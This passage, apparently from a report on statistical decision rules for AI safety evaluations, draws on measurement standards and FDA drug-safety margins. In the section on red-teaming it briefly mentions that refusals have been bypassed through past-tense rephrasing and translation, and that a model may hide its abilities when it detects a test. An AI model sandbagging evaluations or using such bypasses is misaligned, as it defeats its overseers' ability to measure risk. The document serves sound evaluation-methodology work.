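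The burden of proof can be a matter of degree. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* derives it from the losses caused by releasing an unsafe model and by delaying a safe one. Let L be the first loss divided by the second. Releasing the model is then the better choice if the probability that it is unsafe is at most 1/(1 + L).

By this formula, simple acceptance, with its risk of up to 50%, is right only if the two errors are equally bad. A guard band of U, with a risk of up to 2.5%, corresponds to an L of about 39. The police standard of 99.9% implies that fining an innocent driver is about a thousand times as bad as letting a speeding one go. Any rule a developer chooses implies a value for L, even though the developer may not want to state one.

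L can differ between criteria. If the company thinks a false acceptance on harmful requests would be 100 times as bad as a false rejection, its guard band should be 2.33 standard uncertainties wide, and it can allow only 9 harmful answers. For refusals of harmless requests, the two errors are about equally bad, so simple acceptance is reasonable.

The right decision also depends on the purpose of the test. In one of UKAS's examples, a gold miner keeps any ore sample with at least a 0.5% chance of being gold, because throwing away gold would cost him far more than sending a worthless sample to the next stage of grading. An evaluator running a cheap first screen for a dangerous capability can likewise send a model on to deeper testing even if it probably lacks the capability.

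### Errors that the interval leaves out

ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), a guideline on judging conformity, uses "uncertainty" for all the variation in a measurement result, including variation from sources other than sampling. The intervals for the invented assistant cover only sampling variation and are calculated as if every request were independent. An evaluator who sets a guard band from these intervals alone will usually make it too narrow.

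Test designers often write prompts in families of rewordings, which provide less information than independent prompts (Section 2). The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 requests provide about as much information as 526 independent ones. The interval for harmful requests would then run from 1.3% to 4.0%. If the other tests had the same structure, the upper end for false reports would rise from 2.9% to 3.8%, well over the threshold. Refusals would be the only criterion still demonstrated, with an upper end of 4.95% against a limit of 5%. (Putting the reduced number into the Wilson formula is an approximation, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends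 modelling the correlation directly for a published interval.)

The same paper has a real case in which the unit of counting is unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are the unit, the 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful. That is the figure that matters to users, because they receive individual responses.

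Grading errors can be just as important. UKAS lets laboratories rely on human judgement, such as of a sample's smell, if the examiner regularly proves reliable. In one of its examples, the examiner must score at least 99.5% in a daily proficiency test. Even that standard would be too loose for the invented company. Suppose its graders catch every harmful answer but wrongly flag 0.5% of the harmless ones. If the assistant gave 18 harmful answers, the graders would also flag about 5 of the other 982 and report 23, which turns a narrow pass into a narrow fail. If the graders instead never flag a harmless answer but overlook a fifth of the harmful ones, a count of 23 means that the assistant gave about 29, which is a clear fail.

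If the company knows the share s of harmful answers that its graders catch and the share f of harmless answers that they wrongly flag, it can correct the measured rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

The company can estimate s, the share of harmful answers correctly flagged, and f, the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged, by mixing in answers whose correct labels it already knows. This takes a lot of work when the threshold is as low as 2%. To estimate an f of 0.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point, the company would need about 19,000 harmless answers with known labels.

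The choice and wording of the prompts can also make a result misleading. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two public sets of hostile test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chat models. On one measure of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks. But a low harm rate on one kind of request doesn't limit how high the rate could be on another, unless there is reason to think the model responds to both similarly. Attackers have bypassed refusals by rephrasing requests in the past tense or translating them into another language. The company could test each harmful request in several wordings to see how much the rate changes.

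More requests from the same templates, judged by the same graders, would do little about any of these errors. ILAC describes a more useful approach from sports drug testing, where the World Anti-Doping Agency sets one guard band for all its laboratories, usually based on their combined results in an external quality scheme. AI developers could have several teams test the same model, each with its own prompts and graders. The spread of the results would include much of the error that a single team's interval leaves out.

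### What a clean result can prove

Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, sometimes turns up no failures. The July 2026 preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* concludes that such a result on an ordinary test is good evidence about common harms, although no test of feasible size can give good evidence about very rare ones (see Section 1). If none of 520 prompts draws a harmful answer, the true rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A model with a harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful answer. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. The largest of the eight public test suites in the paper has 2,100 prompts.

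The paper measures the strength of a clean result by how much more likely it is from a safer model than from a more dangerous one. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from a model with a harm rate of 0.5% as from one with a rate of 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely from a model at 0.05% as from one at 0.1%, so it does little to distinguish those two.

These figures are for fixed lists of prompts. Skilled red-teamers adapt each attempt to the last response, and the paper extends the calculation to them with two rates: q₁, the chance that the red-teamers get a harmful result from a dangerous model, and q₀, the chance that they get one from an acceptable model. If n independent campaigns find nothing, the likelihood of that result under danger, divided by its likelihood under safety, is

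[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose a campaign has a 0.9 chance of getting harmful results from an unacceptable model (q₁) and a 0.1 chance from an acceptable one (q₀). A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is not. Getting equally strong evidence about a harm rate of 0.1% from a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the campaign gets harmful results from almost any model, and a failure is only 1.5 times as likely if the model is acceptable. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign and should count it as one trial.

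Weak red-teamers have a low q₁, so their failure to find a dangerous capability is little evidence that it is absent. To measure q₁, a developer needs a positive control, a model known to have the capability. According to the paper, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red-teamers succeed against them. Even with a control, a developer can overestimate q₁ if the model under test hides its abilities when it detects a test.

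The preprint has a single author and claims no new mathematics. Its harm rates are assumptions, and its values for q₁ and q₀ are illustrations. But the formula shows why "our red team found nothing" is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how often the same team finds a problem when one exists.

### The cost to good systems

Critics are right that guard bands fail good systems, given the trade-off described in Section 1. ISO accepts a large risk of failing items that only just conform. In a small test, much better systems can fail too. The guard band for injected instructions allows no failures in 500 attempts, so an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the company's limit, would fail the test about 39% of the time.

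UKAS gives the example of a material whose surface roughness must lie between 1.5 and 1.9, measured with a standard uncertainty of 0.05. A sample that measures 1.85 has a 16% chance of being too rough. It passes under simple acceptance but fails with a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty. A manufacturer who uses that guard band and scraps every sample at 1.85 throws away mostly good material, which may be sensible for an aircraft part but wasteful for a doorknob.

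An AI developer can often use a larger test to reduce the chance that an acceptable assistant fails. With 5,000 injection attempts, the guard band would shrink from 0.87 to 0.28 percentage points, the company could allow 36 obeyed instructions, and an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 98% of the time. Automated attempts are usually cheap compared with a delayed launch. The objection is stronger when each trial needs an expert, or when a larger test wouldn't help because most of the uncertainty comes from grading or wording.

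ILAC notes that published limits often already include an allowance for measurement error, and that a further guard band is then unnecessary. If the company had wanted a limit of 2.5% but set it at 2% because it distrusted its test, an extra guard band below 2% would be excessive. ISO recommends setting limits without an allowance for measurement uncertainty, which makes it harder to count the same error twice.

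The four-way rule avoids some of the unfairness, because a conditional fail isn't a finding that the system is dangerous. But the rule only labels the result. ISO has a category for inconclusive results and states that it gives no rules for acting on them. In UKAS's examples, the laboratory repeats an undecided pressure test and sets an undecided electronic component aside.

Setting a component aside has almost no downside, but a company with a launch date needs preset consequences like those in Section 2. These consequences can differ between criteria. A conditional pass on refusals could reasonably lead to release, while one on injected instructions, which are more dangerous, should lead to a larger test first.

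## Judging harm against a preset margin in drug safety trials

Drug regulators often have to decide whether an effective drug does more harm than the treatment it would replace. No trial can prove that two treatments are equally safe, because every result has an error range. A non-inferiority trial tests the weaker claim that the new drug is not worse than the comparator by more than an agreed amount, the non-inferiority margin. The developer bears the burden of proof, as under guarded acceptance in Section 3. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied on such trials for drugs against diabetes, arthritis, gout and asthma.

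### How the test works

Before the trial, the developer and the regulator agree on the margin and the harm they will count. In trials of heart safety, the harm is usually a major cardiovascular event, meaning a heart attack, a stroke or a death from cardiovascular disease. Investigators randomly assign patients to the new drug or the comparator and count how many in each group have an event.

The result is a hazard ratio, which is the rate of events in the drug group divided by the rate in the comparator group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 1.3 means events are 30% more frequent with the new drug. The drug meets the criterion only if the upper end of the 95% interval around the ratio, and not just the ratio itself, is below the margin.

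The two ends of the interval are approximately

HR × exp(±1.96·√(1/a + 1/b))

where HR is the hazard ratio and a and b are the numbers of patients with an event in the two groups.

Yanoff (2018), in *History of the 2008 Cardiovascular Guidance*, a talk to an FDA advisory committee, gave an example with 326 events on the drug and 285 on the comparator. The hazard ratio is 1.14. The standard error of its logarithm is about √(1/326 + 1/285), or 0.081, and exp(1.96 × 0.081) is about 1.17, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 1.14 × 1.17, or 1.33. The drug fails against a margin of 1.3, although the estimate is well below it. The trial failed to rule out a 30% increase in risk, but it did not show an increase of that size, or any increase at all, since the lower end of the interval is 0.98. With twice as many events in each group and the same ratio, the upper end would be 1.28 and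 the drug would pass.

A strict margin therefore needs a large trial. If the drug is really no worse than the comparator, the number of events needed for a 90% chance of passing is about 4·(1.96 + 1.28)²/(ln M)², where M is the margin. Yanoff listed the results for several margins:

| Margin | Events needed | Highest estimate that passes | Patient-years needed if 3% of patients have an event each year |
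|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 1.32 | 2,933 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 4,067 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | 8,533 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 20,367 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 1.04 | 154,233 |

### Two margins for diabetes drugs

The FDA approves diabetes drugs because they lower blood sugar, but a drug can do that and still damage the heart. FDA (2018) lists several findings that raised this concern. In trials of muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, against 9 of 1,351 patients in the control groups. A pooled analysis of 42 trials of rosiglitazone, which was already on sale, suggested that it increased heart attacks by 43%. The usual trials were too small to settle such questions. Condarco and Niyyati (2018), in *Review of Design and Results of Cardiovascular Outcome Trials*, counted only 18 relevant events in the main pre-approval trials of alogliptin, 40 in those of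 saxagliptin and 38 in those of liraglutide.

The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two margins in response. Before applying for approval, a developer had to show that the upper end of the interval was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, and the drug's benefits justified approval, the developer would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3 before approval, a further trial would generally be unnecessary.

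The guidance doesn't derive 1.3 or 1.8. Most members of the FDA's advisory panel had considered an upper limit of 1.2 to 1.4 reasonable, and 1.3 is in the middle of that range. The reason for 1.8 was probably practical. Ruling out 1.8 takes 122 events and ruling out 1.3 takes 611, so a developer could start selling a promising drug after collecting a fifth of the events. Patients got the drug years sooner, but the first of them took it while its risk to the heart was less certain.

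The FDA also added a condition on the estimate, because a drug can meet the margin even when the trial shows that it raises the risk. In a trial with about 470 events, a hazard ratio of 1.5 would have an interval from about 1.25 to just under 1.8. The drug would meet the first margin despite raising the risk by roughly a quarter or more. The FDA wrote that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper end below 1.8.

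By 2018, developers had completed such trials for eight drugs, and all eight had met the FDA's requirement. SAVOR, the trial of saxagliptin, had 16,492 patients and 1,222 events, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 and an interval from 0.89 to 1.12. But 289 patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, against 228 on placebo, a ratio of 1.27 (1.07 to 1.51). Semaglutide reduced major cardiovascular events, but 50 patients who took it had complications of diabetic eye disease, against 29 on placebo. The combined outcome included neither heart failure nor eye disease, so these results could not affect whether the drugs met the margin.

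A new panel met that year to review the guidance and voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring every new diabetes drug to rule out an unacceptable increase in heart risk, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). The members disagreed on the two margins. Most wanted to replace the two-step system, and many liked the idea of a single margin before approval, such as 1.5.

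The FDA went further in March 2020, when it withdrew the 2008 guidance and issued a draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), which was still a draft in May 2026. The draft recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug, including 1,500 patients who take it for a year and 500 who take it for two. It also sets minimum numbers of older patients and of patients with kidney or heart disease. The agency explained that earlier trials had shown no excess risk of the kind the margins covered, and that it wanted broader safety information (FDA, 2020). Developers now have a target for how much evidence to collect, but no general risk margin that the result must meet. The FDA can still ask them to rule out a specific risk when a particular drug raises a concern.

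### Tofacitinib missed its margin

Tofacitinib is a pill for rheumatoid arthritis. After it went on sale, the FDA required a safety trial, ORAL Surveillance, that compared it with TNF inhibitors, a class of injected drugs. *Risk of extended major adverse cardiovascular event endpoints with tofacitinib* reports that the patients were at least 50 years old and had at least one additional risk factor for heart disease. The trial had two primary outcomes, major cardiovascular events and cancers (excluding some skin cancers), each with a margin of 1.8. *JAK inhibitors and adverse cardiovascular events* states that regulators had agreed to the cardiovascular margin beforehand.

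The investigators followed 4,362 patients for a median of four years, as *Long-Term Cardiovascular, Thromboembolic, and Malignancy Safety of Janus Kinase (JAK) Inhibitors* reports. Two groups took tofacitinib at different doses, and the main analysis combined them. *Efficacy and Safety of Filgotinib in Rheumatoid Arthritis Patients* gives the counts:

| Outcome | Tofacitinib (2,911 patients) | TNF inhibitor (1,451 patients) | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
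|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major cardiovascular event | 98 | 37 | 1.33 | 0.91 to 1.94 |
| Cancer | 122 | 42 | 1.48 | 1.04 to 2.09 |

Both estimates are below 1.8, but both intervals extend past it, so tofacitinib missed the margin on both outcomes. The evidence of harm is stronger for cancer because the whole interval is above 1, while the heart result is compatible with no extra risk. Missing the margin for heart risk also depended on the size of the trial. If the investigators had continued until about 215 patients had a cardiovascular event, and the ratio had stayed at 1.33, the upper end of the interval would have dropped just below 1.8 and tofacitinib would have met that margin with the same estimated harm.

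The comparator also makes the result harder to interpret. The American College of Cardiology's *Oral Rheumatoid Arthritis Trial* (2022) notes that the trial had no placebo group, so the extra heart events may mean that tofacitinib harms the heart or that TNF inhibitors protect it. This distinction matters little to a doctor choosing between the two drugs, but it matters more for a patient who cannot take a TNF inhibitor.

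In 2021 the FDA required a stronger boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, for tofacitinib and limited its approved uses to certain patients (FDA, 2021). In *Janus Kinase (JAK) inhibitors*, the FDA also applied the warning to two related drugs, baricitinib and upadacitinib. Tofacitinib stayed on the market. The extra risk for one patient was fairly small. *Janus Kinase Inhibitors in Rheumatoid Arthritis* cites the investigators' estimate that 113 patients would have to take tofacitinib instead of a TNF inhibitor for five years to cause one additional cardiovascular event, and 55 to cause one additional cancer.

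The missed margin was only part of the FDA's case. Healio's *FDA adds black box warning to JAK inhibitors* (2021) quotes the agency's finding of an increase in serious heart events, cancers, blood clots and deaths at both doses. Interim results had shown the increase in clots and deaths only at the higher dose. The margin of 1.8 did not apply to clots, deaths from all causes or either dose separately, so the FDA had to use judgement about much of the evidence that mattered to it.

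### Febuxostat met its margin while deaths rose

Febuxostat and allopurinol both treat gout by lowering uric acid. *Cardiovascular safety of febuxostat and allopurinol in patients with gout* reports that the CARES trial compared them in 6,190 patients who had gout and cardiovascular disease. The trial's primary endpoint combined cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack, non-fatal stroke and urgent surgery for unstable angina.

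According to *Management of gout in chronic kidney disease*, the hazard ratio for this combined outcome was 1.03, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.23. Febuxostat met the preset margin because the upper end of the interval was below 1.3. But the hazard ratio was 1.34 (1.03 to 1.73) for cardiovascular death alone and 1.22 (1.01 to 1.47) for death from any cause.

A combined outcome gives every event the same weight, so a small percentage drop in a common, milder event can offset a large percentage rise in a rarer, more serious one. Suppose two groups are the same size. In the comparator group, 50 patients die and 150 have a non-fatal heart attack. In the drug group, 67 die and 139 have a non-fatal heart attack. Deaths are 34% higher in the drug group, but total events are only 3% higher (206 versus 200).

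The finding on deaths was not conclusive. Both intervals begin just above 1, and among several secondary outcomes, one or two can look harmful by chance. *Review of Urate-Lowering Therapeutics* lists other weaknesses, including the many patients who stopped treatment or were lost to follow-up. Ghang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Increased risk of cardiovascular events and death in the initial phase*, point out that many of the deaths occurred after patients had stopped taking either drug. FAST, a later trial with 6,128 patients, found no statistical difference in cardiovascular safety between the two drugs.

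The FDA acted before FAST reported. *Febuxostat and Cardiovascular Events* recounts that the agency issued an alert on November 15, 2017, based on preliminary results from CARES. The FDA later put a boxed warning on febuxostat because of the deaths. The margin alone would have given it no reason to warn anyone in 2017. Its decision was still reasonable on the evidence it had, because the CARES investigators had planned the analysis of deaths in advance, death is the worst of the four events, and most patients had allopurinol as an alternative. FAST has since weakened the case for the warning.

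### Asthma inhalers and a warning removed

Long-acting beta-agonists, such as salmeterol, keep the airways open for many hours. A large salmeterol trial stopped in 2003 after an interim analysis showed four times as many deaths on salmeterol as on placebo, according to *Long-acting beta-agonists plus inhaled corticosteroids safety*. The FDA put a boxed warning on the whole class. *Loss of Asthma Control in Pediatric Patients after Discontinuation of Long-Acting Beta-Agonists* notes that it was unclear how many patients in the trial had also used anti-inflammatory medicine, which treats the underlying disease. In 2010 the FDA ruled out using these drugs without an inhaled steroid and called for new studies.

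The new trials compared inhalers that contained both medicines with inhalers that contained only the steroid. One of them, AUSTRI, enrolled 11,679 patients aged 12 or over and used a margin of 2.0. Its outcome combined deaths, intubations and hospital stays due to asthma. The hazard ratio was 1.03, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.66, so the combined inhaler met the margin. The other trials met theirs too, and in December 2017 the FDA removed the boxed warning from the combined inhalers. It kept the warning on beta-agonists sold without a steroid, because the trials had not tested them alone.

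AUSTRI's outcome had the same weakness as the one in CARES. Deaths had caused the original alarm, but nobody in the trial died of asthma, so the result came almost entirely from hospital stays. The trial could rule out a doubling of serious asthma events, but it provided little evidence about deaths alone. The FDA's decision is still defensible, since a drug that caused fatal attacks would probably also cause more non-fatal ones, and the trial found no sign of that.

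### Whether the margins are arbitrary

Critics of such margins have a good case in the diabetes guidance. The 2008 panel favoured 1.2 to 1.4, the FDA chose 1.3 and 1.8, and many members of the 2018 panel preferred 1.5. None of the documents includes a calculation of how many extra heart attacks would be acceptable in exchange for better blood sugar control. The cost of the trials probably also influenced the choice. A margin of 1.1 would protect patients better than 1.3, but trials would need more than seven times as many events.

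A fixed ratio also allows more harm in patients at higher risk. If 3% of patients have a major cardiovascular event each year, a ratio of 1.3 means 9 additional events per 1,000 patients a year. If only 0.5% have one, the same ratio means 1.5 additional events.

The best defense of a preset margin is that, even if somewhat arbitrary, it commits the developer before the results are in and forces it to collect enough evidence. The main trials of saxagliptin recorded 40 relevant events before approval, while SAVOR recorded 1,222. SAVOR was large enough to reveal the heart-failure problem, though it wasn't designed to find it. The 2018 panel disagreed about the numbers but agreed that the guidance had been good for patients and doctors.

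This reply justifies having a margin, but not choosing 1.3 over 1.2 or 1.4. Whoever sets a margin should therefore also state how much harm it would allow in absolute terms, so that others can judge whether the benefit is worth it.

### Comparing one assistant with another

AI developers also often argue that a system is safe by comparing it with another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* observes that many AI systems have no settled standard of correct behaviour, so evaluators infer that a system is safe if it is "no worse than baseline". Evaluators can test such a claim if they set a margin in advance.

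Suppose the invented company's previous assistant had answered 20 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and the new one answers 23. The ratio is 1.15, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 2.1, so the company could not rule out a doubling. If both assistants really answered 2% of such requests, ruling out an increase of 30% would take about 15,000 requests for each. If both received the same requests and tended to fail on the same ones, the company could use fewer by analysing the results in pairs.

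The comparator should also stay the same from one release to the next. If each version is 10% worse than the last, each might pass against its predecessor, but the fifth new version would be 61% worse than the original. The company's absolute limit of 2% prevents this drift.

CARES suggests a problem with the company's first criterion, which combines all harmful requests in one rate. If 900 of the 1,000 requests concern minor wrongdoing and 100 concern grave harm, an assistant that answers 20 minor requests and 2 grave ones would fail, at 2.2%. A successor that answers 12 minor requests and 6 grave ones would pass, at 1.8%, despite answering three times as many grave requests. With only 100 grave requests, that increase could be due to chance. The separate criterion for grave requests from Section 2 would catch such a change only if the company tested enough grave requests.

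The outcome for tofacitinib is a poor argument for releasing the assistant after a miss, because patients were already taking that drug and the FDA could warn doctors and restrict its use. The invented company has not released anything, so it is closer to a diabetes drug developer before approval. Under the 2008 guidance, a developer whose studies could not bring the upper end of the confidence interval below 1.8 had to run another large safety trial before it could apply.

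## Judging a system that meets most criteria but not all

The invented assistant met three of its four criteria, so it fails under the rule the company set before testing, which requires all four. Staff who argue that three out of four is good enough are proposing a different rule, and they should know what else would pass under it.

### Five ways to combine results

Under an all-must-pass rule, a single miss fails the system. A set-number rule requires only a certain number of passes, such as any three of four. A compensatory rule combines the results into one score, so a good result on one criterion may offset a poor one on another. Under a worst-result rule, the overall rating is the worst rating on any criterion. A hierarchy makes some criteria absolute and allows some leeway on the rest.

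To average its results, the company has to put them on a common scale, for example by dividing each result by its threshold, so that 1 means exactly at the limit and lower is better. The ratios are 1.15 for harmful requests, 0.62 for refusals, 0.80 for injected instructions and 0.42 for false reports. Their average is about 0.75, which looks like a comfortable pass. Someone who saw only that number wouldn't know that the assistant had missed the criterion for harmful requests.

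For the hierarchy, suppose the company makes three criteria absolute but lets refusals of harmless requests rise to 7% if the assistant meets the other three. The last column of the table shows how many harmful answers the assistant could have given in 1,000 requests and still passed, with its other results unchanged:

| Rule | Verdict | Most harmful answers that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| All four must pass | Fail | 20 |
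| Any three must pass | Pass | 1,000 |
| Average ratio at most 1 | Pass (0.75) | 43 |
| Worst ratio at most 1 | Fail (1.15) | 20 |
| Hierarchy | Fail | 20 |

A rule that passes any system meeting a set number of criteria ignores how badly the system misses the others. An assistant that answered every harmful request would therefore pass if it met enough of the other criteria. An assistant that refused everything would also pass, despite being useless, because it would give no harmful answers, obey no injected instructions and report no false actions.

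Averaging does limit the size of a miss, but the limit depends on choices that have nothing to do with safety. If the company added a fifth criterion that the assistant met perfectly, the average would fall from 0.75 to 0.60 even though the assistant hadn't changed. The limit also depends on the scale. Suppose the company divided success rates by required success rates, so that harmful requests scored 97.7/98 and an average of at least 1 counted as a pass. The assistant would then pass narrowly, at 1.009, but it could have given up to 59 harmful answers and still passed, compared with 43 on the original scale.

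A compensatory rule makes sense when the criteria measure harms that people would trade against each other at a stated rate. A company could reasonably accept a few more needless refusals in exchange for faster answers, since the same users experience both. Offsetting help for a fraudster with fewer needless refusals is much harder to justify, because the victim gets nothing from the exchange. An average can also hide a rise in the worst harm, as the combined outcome in the CARES trial of febuxostat hid a rise in deaths.

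A set-number rule is useful when several tests measure the same thing. Suppose three teams independently test the assistant on harmful requests. Each team has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable assistant and a 5% chance of failing an acceptable one. If the assistant needs a pass from at least two teams, both risks fall to about 0.7%. The benefit shrinks if the teams share prompts or graders, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes. The company's four criteria measure different things, so a low rate of false reports is no evidence that the assistant refuses harmful requests.

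When each criterion has one threshold, the worst-result rule gives the same verdict as the all-must-pass rule. The two rules differ when evaluators sort results into levels, such as low, medium and high risk, because the overall rating can then be something other than pass or fail.

A hierarchy fits many product decisions best, but the company has to assign the criteria to groups before testing, because staff who assign them after seeing the results can make the assistant pass or fail. If only the criterion on injected instructions were absolute and the assistant could miss one of the other three, it would pass. If the company had split harmful requests into grave and minor ones, as Section 2 suggested, and made only the grave ones absolute, the verdict would depend on how many of the 23 answers concerned grave harm.

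### What happens to the two errors

People who have met the problem of multiple testing sometimes worry that four tests give an unsafe system four chances to slip through. Under the all-must-pass rule they do not, and the proof is short:

1. Take an assistant that should not pass. Its true rate is over the limit on at least one criterion, say harmful requests.
2. To pass overall, it must pass every test, including the one for harmful requests.
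3. Its chance of passing overall therefore cannot be higher than its chance of passing that one test.
4. If the company designed the test so that an assistant over the limit passes at most 5% of the time, the chance of passing overall is also at most 5%.

The argument works for any number of criteria, and the tests need not be independent. Statisticians call this kind of test an intersection-union test because an acceptable system is within the limits of every criterion (an intersection), while an unacceptable one is outside the limits of at least one (a union).

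The last step assumes that the 5% limit holds for each separate test. Simple acceptance doesn't meet that limit, since an assistant with a true rate barely over 2% would pass the first test about 56% of the time. The all-must-pass rule then guarantees only that the assistant's chance of passing overall is no higher than about 56%. The proof also covers only hazards that have a criterion.

Multiple testing causes false acceptances when one success is enough. If a drug developer could claim a benefit from any one of ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, a useless drug would succeed about 40% of the time. Requiring three passes out of four is also weak. An assistant that answered 10% of harmful requests would almost certainly fail the test for harmful requests, but if it had a 95% chance of passing each of the other three tests, and the tests were independent,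 it would pass overall about 86% of the time.

Under the all-must-pass rule, a company can reject many good systems. If a good system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the company would reject about four in ten such systems.

| Number of criteria | Chance of passing all, at 95% each | Chance needed on each for 95% overall |
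|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 81% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.7% |

These figures assume that the results are independent. If the results tend to rise and fall together, the loss is smaller. With ten criteria, the chance of passing all of them can be from 50% to 95%, depending on how the results are related.

Staff are right that with four tests, one miss is unsurprising. A good assistant with a 95% chance of passing each test would still miss at least one criterion 19% of the time. But the company could have calculated this before testing and paid for larger tests. By the formula in Section 2, a test would have needed about 7,400 requests to give an assistant with a true rate of 1.5% a 95% chance of showing that its rate is under 2%. A 95% chance of passing all four criteria requires a 98.7% chance on each, which would have taken about 10,100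 requests for this test. The company could also have dropped criteria that add little, since each extra criterion makes a good assistant more likely to fail.

### How drug regulators handle two required outcomes

Drug regulators use the all-must-pass rule when a drug has to do more than one thing to be worth approving. Trials in Alzheimer's disease, for instance, have often required an improvement in memory and thinking and also in a broader measure of how the patient is doing. A drug that raises test scores without noticeably improving the patient's life would not be much use. When a trial succeeds only if it shows an effect on every one of several outcomes, those outcomes are called co-primary endpoints.

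The FDA's 2022 guidance on multiple endpoints follows the argument above. Investigators test each co-primary endpoint at the usual 5% level and need no correction for multiple testing, because they cannot pick the more favourable result. The guidance also warns that requiring success on every endpoint lowers a trial's chance of succeeding. A trial with an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints has only a 64% chance of succeeding on both. The European Medicines Agency's guidance takes the same position.

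Because the all-must-pass rule makes it so difficult for good drugs to pass, a developer might propose a looser test for each endpoint. The FDA generally rejects this because it would weaken the evidence for each effect the agency considers essential. The same problem would arise if the invented company loosened all four of its tests so that an assistant exactly at a limit would pass that test 47% of the time. If the tests were independent, an assistant at the limit on all four would still pass overall only about 5% of the time. But an assistant at the limit on harmful requests and excellent on everything else would pass about 47% of the time. The looser tests are safe only if a bad system is bad in every respect, which the company has no reason to assume.

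Developers who want to reject fewer good systems should therefore use larger tests or fewer criteria. They have to choose either one before seeing the results, which is probably why people whose system has narrowly missed a criterion prefer to argue about the pass rule.

### When the criteria are an alarm

The same condition can be strict in one evaluation and lenient in another. If a hospital laboratory required "human level on all four tasks" before letting a model check its staff's work, the condition would be strict, since a model with one weak skill would fail. The condition would be lenient if it had to be met to trigger an alarm about a dangerous capability, because one weak skill would prevent the alarm.

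Anthropic used a condition of this kind when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It gave the model four tasks from LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical biology research. The tasks covered reading scientific figures, understanding laboratory protocols, planning genetic cloning and analysing DNA and protein sequences. To meet the threshold, the model had to reach the human baseline on all four. It did so on three, so it did not meet the threshold.

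The alarm is lenient if it requires human-level results on all four tasks, because a model can avoid it by falling short on any one. As a safety test, this is a set-number rule that requires one pass out of four. The intersection-union argument then protects against false alarms. Multiplying the probabilities makes good systems more likely to fail under an all-must-pass rule, but here it makes dangerous systems more likely to be missed. If a model is at human level on all four tasks and each independent test has a 90% chance of showing it, the alarm sounds only about 66% of the time.

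An alarm that sounds when any one task reaches human level has the opposite weakness. A harmless model with a 5% chance of a misleading result on each task would set it off about 19% of the time. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to further testing, but it would be expensive if every alarm stopped a release.

The main argument for requiring all four is that a dangerous project may need every skill, so a model that lacks one cannot complete it alone. But the people Anthropic was worried about would be working with the model. A user could perhaps read figures herself, for instance, and rely on the model for the rest. Developers should require all the skills only if they have evidence that a user couldn't supply the missing one. Otherwise, three out of four is a near-threshold result and should lead to closer testing. Anthropic did not rely on LAB-Bench alone, and it gave Claude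 Opus 4 the stricter safeguards based on other evidence, including an uplift trial.

### GPT-4o's borderline persuasion rating

OpenAI used a worst-result rule when it assessed GPT-4o in 2024. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, then had four categories: cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated the model low, medium, high or critical in each category, and the highest rating became the overall rating. GPT-4o was rated medium in persuasion and low in the other three, so its overall rating was medium.

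Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, recounts that OpenAI used preregistered thresholds and rated persuasion risk separately for speech and text. For speech, it compared the model's audio clips and conversations with human ones and rated the risk low. For text, it compared the model's output with articles written by people, and the result "marginally" crossed from low to medium. The text rating determined the persuasion rating, which determined the overall rating.

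OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o reports that the model's text was not more persuasive than human-written articles in aggregate, but was more persuasive in 3 of 12 comparisons. Averaging the twelve comparisons, the speech and text results, or the four categories would have made the model look safer. OpenAI instead based the rating on the borderline result, which is the cautious choice for an evaluation meant to warn of danger.

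The choice had little consequence for OpenAI, because its framework at the time allowed it to release models rated medium or lower after safeguards. GPT-4o would have been eligible for release with either overall rating. The case shows that a company will let one borderline result determine a label, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if the label blocked a launch.

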